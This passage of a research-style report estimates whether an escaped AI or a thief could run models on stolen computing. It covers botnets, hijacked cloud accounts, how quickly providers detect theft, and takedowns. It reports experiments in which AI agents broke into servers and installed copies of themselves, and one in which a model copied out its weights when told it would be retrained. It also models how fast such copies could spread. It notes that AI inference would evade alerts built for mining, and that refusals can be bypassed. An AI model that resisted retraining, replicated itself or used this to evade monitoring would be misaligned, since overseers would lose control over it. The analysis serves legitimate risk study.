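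Chen and colleagues tested more recent hardware, using the Petals software to run a 30-billion-parameter model on three Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The links carried 331 and 76.5 megabits a second. Network transfer took 58 milliseconds per step, or 56.6% of the total time, compared with 10 milliseconds and 17.8% when the same cards were in one data centre.

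Those percentages imply about 102 milliseconds per step. At that speed, each of the 32 conversations would get about ten tokens a second, for a total of about 310. This assumes that the 58 milliseconds cover both links, which is consistent with the link speeds, since 416 kilobytes would take about 55 milliseconds to cross one and then the other.

| Test | Model | Hardware and link | Tokens a second per conversation |
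|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion | Volunteers' graphics cards, internet | About 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, three states | LLaMA, 30 billion | Three RTX 5090s, 76.5 and 331 megabits a second | About 10, calculated |
| Chen and colleagues, one site | LLaMA, 30 billion | Three RTX 5090s, 45 gigabits a second | About 18, calculated |
| Hugging Face | Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | One Mac with 512 GB of memory, no network | About 15 |

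Three top-end cards on good American connections are a very favourable case. Chen and colleagues put typical home connections at 20 to 500 megabits a second. They write that sending 5 megabytes over typical home uplinks takes 25 to 200 milliseconds, but at those speeds it would take between 80 milliseconds and 2 seconds, so homes are even worse suited to the job than their example suggests.

Better software has brought moderate gains. BloomBee raises throughput by up to 1.76 times and cuts average latency by up to 43% compared with Petals and another system. Tong and colleagues report 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralised systems on average, and 3.6 times at best, for models of up to tens of billions of parameters. However, what they call ultra-low bandwidth includes speeds of hundreds of megabytes a second, several times the fastest home connection in Chen and colleagues' range.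 Gains of this size would bring the 88-card chain to perhaps half a token a second.

### One machine with a lot of ordinary memory

Large 4 ran faster on a single Mac than BLOOM did on a network of volunteers' machines, which suggests that stolen machines with more memory would be more useful than a larger number of machines. Few home computers have enough memory. Spider's Web gives 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory as typical for a gaming PC. But companies routinely buy servers with hundreds of gigabytes to run databases or many virtual machines, and these servers can hold a large model without accelerators.

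The limit on such a server is its memory bandwidth. At 4 bits, the 52 billion active parameters amount to 26 gigabytes, which the processor has to read for every token. A current server processor with 12 memory channels can read about 460 gigabytes a second, so

*460 ÷ 26 = about 18 tokens a second at most.*

With 49 billion active parameters the limit would be 19, and with the actual file, which averages 4.6 bits, it is about 15.

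The Mac's result shows how close a real system comes to such a limit. Apple rates that machine's memory bandwidth at 819 gigabytes a second. The 4-bit file doesn't fit in its 512 gigabytes of memory, so Hugging Face, which hosts the download, must have used a smaller one. Depending on the file, the theoretical limit was between about 33 and 55 tokens a second, and the measured 15 was 27% to 45% of it. A server that reached the same share of its limit would produce 4 to 8 tokens a second.

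The server would generate about four to seven tokens a second, which is about as fast as a person reads aloud or a little faster. At that speed, an agent could write 50,000 tokens in two to three and a half hours. The chain of home graphics cards would need two and a half days and would break more than 500 times in that period. The server can run this fast because the model is a mixture of experts, so the server reads only part of the weights for each token. With a dense trillion-parameter model, it would have to read all 525 gigabytes for every token and would generate less than one token a second.

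Long inputs are the server's weak point because reading them takes a lot of arithmetic. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads, so a history of 100,000 tokens takes about 10 quadrillion operations. The 64-core server processor in the Monero comparison peaks at 5 trillion operations a second, and at that rate it would take about 35 minutes. Eight H100s would take just over a second at their peak rate. Newer server processors have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and would be several times faster than the older one. An agent that keeps its working memory also has to read its history only once.

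The memory can be spread across several machines. Servers in the same data centre can exchange results in well under a millisecond, so a short chain of three servers with 256 gigabytes each could hold the 4-bit version with little loss of speed. Given the usual quotas, a thief with a hijacked cloud account may find these servers easier to get than accelerators. There seems to be no public count of the large-memory servers criminals control, and it can't be estimated from mining income, because mining needs so little memory.

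A single home PC can also run the model if its drive has 605 gigabytes free, which many PCs lack. Unsloth recommends enough memory to hold the whole file for best performance, but the software can read the missing parts from disk as it needs them. A fast solid-state drive delivers about 5 gigabytes a second, so reading the 26 gigabytes needed for each token takes a little over five seconds. This is almost as fast as the 88-card chain and needs no network. Running 88 PCs separately would be better than chaining them, because together they would produce about 17 tokens a second and one owner switching off would stop only one copy.

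### Whether size is the right test

All this assumes that the thief wants a model with a trillion parameters. Small models keep improving, though, and a model that fits on one gaming card avoids every difficulty of chaining machines together. If next year's small model can do what this year's largest can, the thief would only have to wait a year to run a model that capable on a single stolen card.

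Epoch AI has tried to measure that delay. In a data insight that the Longterm Wiki preserves, it estimates that a single RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises the result as frontier performance reaching consumer hardware within a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size, so limiting models to those that fit on one card apparently makes little difference on the benchmarks it used.

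Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. The same lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of 6 to 12 months amounts to 7 to 14 points. OpenAI's o3 scored about 4.4 points more than o1, which the company had released four months earlier.

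An RTX 5090 is also far better than the typical stolen card. Its 32 gigabytes hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters, while a card with 6 gigabytes free can hold about 10 billion at 4 bits. Epoch AI's estimate therefore applies to only a small minority of infected PCs. That minority could still be enough, because if one in ten of the 8,000 usable cards in the hypothetical botnet had 16 gigabytes, the operator could run 800 separate copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, each at a comfortable speed.

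Models of that size can already do some of what worries people about an escaped AI. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B installed a working copy of itself in a third of the runs where it didn't refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, never managed to install the copy it was given. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Qwen model could pass the copying to a second agent while GPT-5 had to do everything in one session, but it still undermines the idea that only a frontier-scale model is dangerous.

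The trend is likely to continue. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The estimate covers only training compute, but a model that takes less compute to train can usually be smaller too. Stolen home hardware will therefore support more tasks each year, whatever happens to botnets.

The objection applies more to a human criminal than to a runaway AI. A criminal wants a job done and can use whichever model does it. An AI that wants to preserve itself can't switch to a smaller model, because its goals and abilities are in its weights. If it gave a Qwen model its own instructions and notes, that model would still be a different system and might not share any of the original's aims.

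Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, would preserve more. The copy would pick up much of the original's style and some of its skill, but would probably lose rarely used knowledge and do worse on long tasks. It is uncertain whether it would inherit hidden goals. Distillation also needs the hardware the thief lacks. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 27-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of answers takes 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. At 40% of peak, that is about 1,100 H100-hours, or six days on eight H100s. Generating the answers would also cost $21,000 at Mistral's list price for Large 4.

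### Training over the internet

An actor that couldn't steal a suitable model might hope to train one on stolen machines. Conventional training isn't feasible over home connections because the machines must constantly exchange updates. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in their tests. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 GPUs spread over three continents.

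On paper, a botnet could repeat the INTELLECT-1 training run. Training on about a trillion tokens took some 6 × 10²² operations. A botnet of a million PCs might plausibly deliver the equivalent of 100 H100s, which could perform that many operations in a week. But each participant in a DiLoCo run needs enough memory for the whole model, along with the corrections and running averages that training requires. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes. Prime Intellect's participants each had a server with eight H100s. A home graphics card with 6 gigabytes free couldn't take part unless the operator also split every copy of the model across dozens of homes.

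The exchanges would be slow too. Ten billion parameter changes at 8 bits each come to 10 gigabytes, which takes over an hour to upload at 20 megabits a second. A trillion would take more than four and a half days, many times longer than the average infected PC stays online. A volunteer can schedule a machine's departure or leave it running overnight to finish a step, but an infected PC disappears without warning, and its work since the last exchange is lost.

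Frontier-scale training is even further out of reach. According to NVIDIA, Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s. The botnet would fall short of that by a factor of 30, even if memory and connections were no obstacle. Scattered machines are better suited to one part of modern training, in which a trained model generates many practice answers and a program scores them. In 2025, Prime Intellect spread that work across the internet for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, but a central group of accelerators still had to update the weights and send every new version to the other machines.

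## How quickly stolen computing is detected and removed

Owners and providers keep taking stolen machines back, so a thief who wants a fixed number has to keep capturing new ones. Once captures and losses balance,

*machines held = machines captured per day × average days each is kept.*

A thief who wants to maintain a pool of 100 GPU servers must hijack 100 a day if each stays under their control for a day, but only about three a day if each stays for a month.

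| Average time kept | Captures a day needed to hold 100 machines |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,400 |
| 1 day | 100 |
| 1 week | 14 |
| 1 month | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 0.3 |

The average in the formula is a mean, which can be far from the typical case. Suppose a thief keeps four out of five servers for 5 days and the fifth for 122. The mean is 28 days, so holding 100 servers takes three or four captures a day, rather than the 20 that the median of 5 days would suggest. At any moment, about 86 of the 100 would be servers that last 122 days. Even if most victims react quickly, most of the servers a thief holds may therefore belong to the few owners who don't monitor them.

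Index.vn's *gen z uses a meme to uncover the worlds largest botnet* reports that Kimwolf, the botnet of Android TV boxes, had about two million devices and was infecting tens of thousands of new ones a day. If that means 20,000 to 90,000 a day, the operators kept each device for roughly 22 to 100 days on average. The true average was probably longer, because Kimwolf was still growing and some of the new devices added to the total instead of replacing losses.

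### Leaked cloud keys

To measure how quickly attackers abuse leaked cloud keys, researchers can create keys for an account they control, publish them where developers often leak keys by accident, and record when somebody first tries them.

The security firm Clutch left AWS keys on more than a dozen websites, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Attackers used the keys on the software-sharing sites GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes. They took several hours to use those on Pastebin and two other sites, and one to five days to use those on Reddit, Stack Overflow and GitLab. Nobody used the keys on npm, a library of JavaScript packages, or in private GitHub notes.

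AWS quarantined the exposed keys, which limits the holder's ability to create some resources but leaves the keys working. Intruders could still log in to Clutch's test accounts, look around and try to start resource-intensive jobs. Only the customer can revoke a key, and Clutch found that most customers are slow to do so. Attackers also often acted before AWS's alerts reached customers.

AWS can quarantine exposed keys within minutes. In 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, planted keys on GitHub. IT Brew's *honeypot finds cryptojackers moving fast* (2023) describes how GitHub's automatic scan found them and notified AWS, which applied the quarantine. According to Unit 42, this happened about two minutes after publication, while the intruders needed about five. Unit 42 then replaced the quarantine with its own policy to watch the intruders work, so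 the mining it recorded shows what happens when the provider doesn't step in.

Some of those who try leaked keys are not thieves. An experimenter who wrote for the SANS Internet Storm Center received alerts within minutes of posting keys on GitHub, but nearly all the attempts to use them came from one company. Dark Reading's *Hunting Cybercriminals with AWS Honey Tokens* cites an older study that found an 83% chance that somebody would use a key posted on GitHub. That figure presumably includes use by security firms and researchers as well as criminals.

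These studies cover only keys in places that anyone can search. If an intruder copies a key from a company's server, scanning public websites won't find it, and the provider has to recognise the theft from how the intruder uses the key. The studies also can't show how long an ordinary customer takes to respond, because the customer in each experiment was a researcher waiting for the attack.

### Machines in a hijacked account

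A cloud provider can notice a hijacked account before the intruder starts any machines on it. AWS detected the mining campaign of November 2025 partly because the intruder used credentials from an unfamiliar network and made requests that were unusual for those accounts. Connections to known mining sites triggered other alerts. Customers who had turned on closer monitoring could also get a warning when a mining program ran.

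Microsoft lists similar signs from its investigations. A user who had never started a machine started many, or GPUs appeared in an account that had never used any, often in a region where the customer had no business. Microsoft calls a connection to a mining pool a strong indication of compromise. Its investigators look for quota increases among the first things they check, because a thief who wants more machines than the account allows has to request an increase, and the provider reviews such requests.

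After an alert, the customer normally still has to delete the machines and revoke the credentials to end the theft. In the November campaign, the intruder had also locked the machines against deletion, so victims had to unlock them first. AWS doesn't report how long the miners ran, which is needed to estimate the computing lost.

An intruder could also have access to an account for a month and get only a few hours of computing from it. Microsoft saw quotas rise up to a month before the intruder used them. In one attack, the intruder then started all the machines within three hours.

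Billing reveals thefts that the other alerts miss, but slowly. Cloud providers usually send invoices monthly, so a theft that starts just after one invoice could run for weeks before the next. Customers can shorten this delay by setting up spending alerts, but a company that already spends millions on computing may not notice a few thousand dollars more.

Documented thefts last from minutes to months. The intruder who rented eight A100s in November 2025 released them after five minutes, and the theft of nearly $1 million in model queries in 2026 took less than eight hours. US prosecutors say that Charles O. Parks III ran his fraud from January to August 2021. Parks had opened the accounts himself, so no outside customer would see the bill and complain. The providers asked about his unusual usage and unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. His case is therefore a better guide to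 how long a provider may tolerate a customer who seems legitimate than to how long a hijacked account stays in use.

### Company networks

Activity in a cloud account leaves a record with the provider, but on a company's own servers, its security staff may be the only people watching for an intruder. The usual measure here is dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to a news article that Fixed Intel reposted.

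Mandiant calculates the median from its own investigations of targeted attacks, so the figure leaves out home users, companies that never called Mandiant, and intrusions nobody has found. It probably also leaves out most ordinary cryptojacking, since few companies hire expensive investigators to remove a miner. It covers only the time until detection, not the time needed to remove the intruder.

Some of the short dwell times come from attackers who announce themselves. The victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals demand money to restore data. An attacker who wants to keep using the computers has no reason to alert the victim. Organisations that discovered the intrusion themselves took a median of 9 days, compared with 25 for those that heard from an outsider, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and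 ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

Espionage intrusions are a closer comparison for a thief who wants long-term access to stolen computing. They lasted a median of 122 days, the same as for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false names. BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment, stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators often can't tell when such an intrusion began, and some may be older than they appear.

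Intruders stay longest on hardware that is of little use to an AI. The network equipment that BRICKSTORM infects has minimal storage and can't run ordinary security software (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A GPU server is much more valuable, but its owner pays a lot for it and has reason to monitor its performance, so a thief would keep access for much less than 393 days.

### Home devices

The owner of an infected TV box gets no bill or alert, and the box still plays films. If the malware drew an extra 5 watts all year, the electricity would cost about $7 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes boxes sold through Best Buy and Walmart for around $400 that require intrusive software that relays strangers' traffic.

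An owner who suspects an infection may be unable to remove it. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that the malware on the XCPE botnet's TV boxes reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage after a restart and switches off Google's built-in malware check. Synthient advises owners to throw these boxes away, according to Cybernews.

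Internet providers can find infected devices more easily than the devices' owners can. Researchers who have sinkholed a botnet can pass the list of infected connections to the providers, who can warn their customers. The Shadowserver Foundation is doing this for Sality, the old botnet of Windows computers. The work is slow because somebody still has to clean or replace each device.

Botnets of home devices can therefore last for years.

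| Botnet | Period under the operator's control | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 to early 2009, for the most part | An industry group took over its control domains |
| 911 S5 | 2014 to July 2022 | The operator closed the service |
| Sality | 2003 to August 2026 | Police and security firms cut off the infected machines |
| XCPE | At least 2024 to November 2026 | Google and its partners disabled the servers |
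| Kimwolf, early versions | August 2025 to March 2026 | Authorities seized the control servers |

A computer can stay infected long after the operator has lost the use of it, as happened with the Conficker worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Conficker used about a month before the worm appeared, but millions of people hadn't installed it. An industry group then registered the domains from which infected PCs were due to fetch instructions, which left the PCs almost useless to the people who had infected them. A decade later, estimates still put the number of infected PCs at several hundred thousand.

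911 S5 also shut down twice. It closed in 2022 after announcing a break-in, returned under a new name in 2023, and closed again when the authorities seized its servers in May 2024.

Sality lasted longest because its infected machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike used this design against the operator by corrupting the lists the machines used to find each other. Police had been working on the case since 2017. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026).

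### Losing everything at once

An owner who cleans an infected PC removes one machine from a botnet, but a takedown, in which police or companies seize or disable the control servers, can remove every machine on the same day.

A thief can easily plan for losing machines one at a time. If the thief holds about 100 machines on average, and they drop out independently and are replaced at a steady rate, the number held usually stays between about 80 and 120. A few spare copies are then enough to keep a model split across the machines running, as with the chains of home graphics cards. Spares don't help in a takedown, which removes them along with the machines they were meant to replace.

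If both kinds of loss happen at constant average rates, the time a machine stays useful is

*average days kept = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ average days to a single loss + 1 ÷ average days to a general loss).*

If a TV box would stay infected for 1,000 days but the operator loses the whole botnet every 150 days on average, the operator keeps the box for about 130 days, and better cleaning by owners would hardly change that. The same risk of losing everything at once makes almost no difference for a cloud server that lasts one day. Takedowns therefore matter most for home devices, and quick alerts for cloud servers.

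Cloud thefts also have general losses, on a smaller scale. When a customer revokes a stolen credential and shuts down the machines started with it, the thief loses all of them, whether there were 2 or 280, so it makes more sense for the capture formula to count accounts than machines. A provider that recognises one intruder's habits can search for them in every other account, which is how AWS found that the November thefts were connected. The intruder in that campaign distributed the mining program through a single public file with more than 100,000 downloads. Docker Hub removed the file, which stopped new downloads but not the copies already running.

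Recovery takes longer for machines that normally last longer. If a thief starts again from nothing and captures machines at the old rate,

*share regained after t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average days kept).*

Reaching 90% takes 2.3 times as long as the average machine is kept. That is two or three days for servers kept for a day, but more than seven months for home devices kept for 100 days.

The estimate for home devices assumes that the operator loses them in the takedown. But seizing a control server leaves the malware in place, and if the devices are programmed to try another address, the operator can regain most of them within hours. A patch reduces new infections but does not remove malware from machines already infected, so the botnet shrinks only as fast as owners clean or discard those machines.

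### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The botnet Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf are the best-documented example of both kinds of loss. Unit 42 dates Aisuru to August 2024, when it infected routers, cameras and similar devices, and dates the move to TV boxes to around August 2025.

In September 2025, soon after US authorities dismantled a rival botnet called RapperBot, Aisuru grew rapidly. Within days, the number of devices contacting its control servers rose from about 50,000 a day to nearly 200,000, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Aisuru took over some of RapperBot's devices. The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet had 800,000 devices by mid-October.

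The network operator Lumen then began discarding traffic to every control server it could identify. It blocked more than 550 in about four months, or four to five a day, but Clubic reports that the botnet's operators replaced them within hours each time. The blocking made more work for the operators, but they kept control of the devices.

In December somebody disabled the domains that the infected boxes used to find their instructions. XLab counted at least three such takedowns that month, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*, while Unit 42 counted two. The operators responded by moving the control address to a directory that no domain registrar can change.

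On 2 January 2026 Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread. According to Krebs on Security (2026), this slowed Kimwolf's growth somewhat, but several other botnets soon copied the method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the control infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two of those competitors, JackSkid and Mossad. A Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf was under arrest by May.

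Kimwolf's operators held at least several hundred thousand boxes for about five months, with interruptions. At an estimated 5 to 6 usable H100-equivalents for a botnet of that kind, the boxes could have supplied roughly 20,000 H100-hours over that period if anyone had used them for computing.

What came back afterwards is less clear. In August 2026 Unit 42 described a new version of Kimwolf, and CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* presented it as a recovery from the police action. But Unit 42 had found that version on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure, so it shows that the operators had prepared for a takedown but does not show that they regained their devices after one. Neither source reports how many boxes run it, and CyberScoop notes that a different group may be behind it.

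Other botnets began to replace Kimwolf. The day before the seizure, Nokia researchers reported a newcomer that had infected tens of thousands of TV boxes and was deleting its rivals' malware, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* reports that a botnet called Dysphoria had 200,000 devices by the summer. That is about a ninth of Kimwolf's estimated peak size.

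Attack statistics do not clearly show what effect the takedown had. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) blocked 805 attacks of more than a trillion bits a second in the second quarter of 2026, over six times as many as in the first. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare connects with the police action. That explanation is hard to accept because the number of attacks peaked in the three months right after the seizure. Attack counts also depend on how often operators use their devices, so they are a weak measure of how many devices the operators control.

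For a new operator, the supply of vulnerable boxes matters more than whether an old botnet survives. Police disrupted several networks of home devices in 2026, and each time other groups were already infecting the same kinds of hardware. But the next botnet might delete any software that another actor had placed on boxes infected by Kimwolf.

### Whether AI inference would be easier to notice than mining

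Nearly all the durations above come from cases of mining, proxy services, attacks and espionage. Someone who used the same machines to run a language model would leave different traces. The comparison below is inferred from how existing alerts work and what running a model requires, not from measurements of actual thefts.

The clearest advantage of running a language model on stolen computers, rather than mining cryptocurrency, is that a model doesn't need to connect to a mining pool. These connections are among the most reliable signs of cryptojacking because few companies have a legitimate reason to make them. Software that runs language models is common, so finding it on a company's server is weak evidence of a break-in. A monitoring system might detect a miner within minutes but fail to flag a model that runs on the same processor for weeks.

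Downloading the model is more conspicuous. The 605-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4 takes about eight minutes to download over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits. A download of that size would stand out in a small company's traffic, but probably not at an AI laboratory, where staff download models every day.

Memory use reveals the theft mainly on home PCs. Monero mining needs a little over 2 gigabytes of main memory and can run alongside other programs. But a language model fills most of a graphics card's memory for as long as it is loaded, so the owner's games would run badly or fail to start. The card would also be loud and hot. An RTX 3060 uses about 170 watts at full load, which would add around $20 a month to an electricity bill at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the model were split across many homes and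 used efficiently, it would also take up each home's upload capacity, degrading video calls.

A thief who rents a machine with eight A100s through a hijacked cloud account, at $32.77 an hour, adds $786 a day to the victim's bill, or about $23,600 a month. A small online shop would notice that on its first invoice, but a company with a large AI budget might mistake the charge for one of its own projects. Running a model also takes far fewer of these machines than a miner needs to earn much, so alerts triggered by hundreds of new machines could miss a theft of similar value when the computing is used for AI.

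The earliest signs in a cloud account are the same for mining and inference. A credential used from an unfamiliar place, a quota request in a new region or the first GPU in an account that had none will look suspicious before the thief has installed anything. Inference is probably about as easy to notice as mining in an ordinary hijacked account, easier on a home PC, and harder on a server that already runs AI software.

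The need for profit could also make mining thefts unusually short. Microsoft says miners have to start machines very quickly to make money, which creates the patterns its alerts detect. A thief who needed only a few machines for their own use wouldn't face the same pressure. Mining cases may therefore understate how long a small AI theft could last, though they are still the best available evidence on stolen cloud machines.

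### Thefts missing from the data

Published durations cover only detected thefts. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is still undetected can't appear in Mandiant's figures for that year, so the longest thefts are the most likely to be missing. Planted-key studies avoid this problem because the researchers know about every key from the start, but these studies measure how soon abuse begins and seldom how long it would last with a real victim.

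Very short thefts are also missing from the published record. When a provider quarantines a key within two minutes, there is usually no bill and nothing for a security firm to report. Firms that publish incident reports also tend to choose expensive or unusual cases. The published record may therefore make the typical theft look longer than it is, while omitting the rare theft that lasts for years.

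These errors don't cancel out, because the capture formula depends on the mean. Suppose 99% of stolen servers last one day and 1% run unnoticed for a year. A researcher who saw only the detected thefts would conclude that a thief needs 100 captures a day to hold 100 servers. The true mean is 4.6 days, so 22 captures a day would be enough, and almost four fifths of the servers held at any time would come from the unnoticed 1%.

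## AI agents that have taken computing without permission

Most computing thieves on record are people, though some use AI tools. AI agents have also taken computing without permission, usually because researchers told them to as a test. In at least two cases, they did it without such an instruction.

### Palisade's replication experiment

The most complete test comes from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In the main version of their May 2026 experiment, they gave an agent a single prompt to break into a target server through a deliberate flaw in a web application and find login details there. The agent then had to install a working copy of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The target was a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine, on the same GPU server as the attacker. A run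 counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The two Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well a frontier model can set up a stolen server, but not whether it could copy itself there. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100. Its 33% success rate comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%.

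The higher success rates, which exclude refusals, are the better guide when a criminal or an AI pursuing its own plan wants the copies. A criminal can reword the prompt or retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing, and an AI presumably wouldn't refuse to carry out its own plan. These rates are rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

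Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of servers far more often than it produced a working copy of itself. After its first success, it faced two more rounds of targets with different flaws, starting each time from a server that an earlier copy had set up. It gained full control of the target in 64% of runs in the first round, 94% in the second and 96% in the third, but produced a working copy in only 19%, 9% and 6%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for their working notes. Better agent software could probably fix many of these problems without a smarter model.

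The team also tested a chain across machines it had set up in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, and each new copy then attacked the next machine. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. At a success rate of 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so this single chain is evidence that such spread is possible but not that it is typical.

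The targets were much easier to attack than most real servers. The prompt named the machine to attack, each application had one simple flaw, and there was no firewall or intrusion detection. The applications also held login details for the underlying server, which real ones rarely do. Every target had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test that step.

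### Earlier tests of ability and willingness

Previous experiments had left out the break-in or tested each skill separately. According to Air and colleagues, *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the model had been given direct access to the destination. The gap between that 70% and Palisade's results is partly due to the extra work of breaking in, although the models and software also differed.

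*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of them, as Air and colleagues report. The scoring is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time will score just over 50%. An agent also has to complete the steps in sequence to replicate, so it can score well on separate tasks and still rarely finish the whole job.

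The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that AI models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Air and colleagues note that it reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in those evaluations. This is reassuring about the models tested, but an evaluation may give a model no reason to copy itself. In other experiments that Air and colleagues summarise, researchers gave models a reason. More than half of the models in one study tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were pressured to keep a service running. After training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

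### When copies multiply

A copy on a stolen server can try to take further servers until its owner removes it. If each attempt takes *t* hours and the copy survives for *T* hours on average, it makes about *T ÷ t* attempts. With a success rate of *p*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes is

*R = p × T ÷ t.*

The population grows only while R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, exceeds 1 and vulnerable servers remain. Air and colleagues put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes. If each attempt takes a full hour and has a 33% chance of success (*p*), copies must survive for more than three hours on average for R to exceed 1.

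| Measured success rate | Survival needed at one hour per attempt |
|---|---|
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 3 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first round) | 5 hours |
| 9% (same model, second round) | 11 hours |
| 6% (same model, third round) | 16 hours |
| 1.4% (same model, third round, with refusals) | 70 hours |

The last row probably overstates the effect of refusals, because a refusal takes much less than an hour and the agent could try again. Companies usually take days to detect an intruder, which would be long enough at any of these rates. But thefts of accelerators can end within minutes.

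Time spent looking for targets makes the condition harder to meet. If a copy needs a day to find a suitable server and an hour to attack it, *t* is 25 hours and the copy must survive for 75 hours. But a model on one GPU can serve several agents at once, so the copy could pursue several targets in parallel and reduce the average time per attempt.

If copies appear and disappear at steady rates, the time the population takes to double is

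*doubling time = 0.69 ÷ (p ÷ t − 1 ÷ T).*

If each copy of an agent tries to copy itself once an hour and succeeds one time in three, the number of copies doubles about every 8 hours when each lasts 4 hours, and every 2.4 hours when each lasts a day. Surviving longer than a day speeds up growth only slightly, because the number would still take about 2.1 hours to double if nobody ever removed a copy.

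A line of copies that starts from one server can also die out early by bad luck. Under the same assumptions, the chance of this is *1 ÷ R*, which is three in four if copies last 4 hours and one in eight if they last a day. If copies last a day and an actor starts with ten independent servers, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in a billion.

The copies are unlikely to stay independent for long, because defenders who recognise one can search for the others. Growth also gets harder as copies use up the easiest targets, so the success rate of the first few break-ins would overstate that of later ones.

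### How many GPU servers are within reach

If the number of copies doubles every 2.4 hours, one copy becomes about a thousand in a day and a million in two days. Growth that fast soon uses up the vulnerable GPU servers, so their supply limits the total number of copies far more than the speed of copying does.

If *S* servers are within reach, and owners remove copies without fixing the flaw that let them in, the population levels off at

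*S × (1 − 1 ÷ R).*

With R at 8, copies would occupy seven eighths of the reachable servers. Better hacking that raised R without opening up new targets could add only the last eighth, whereas doubling the number of vulnerable servers would double the number of copies. If owners also fix the flaw when they remove a copy, that server leaves the pool for good, and the number of copies eventually falls.

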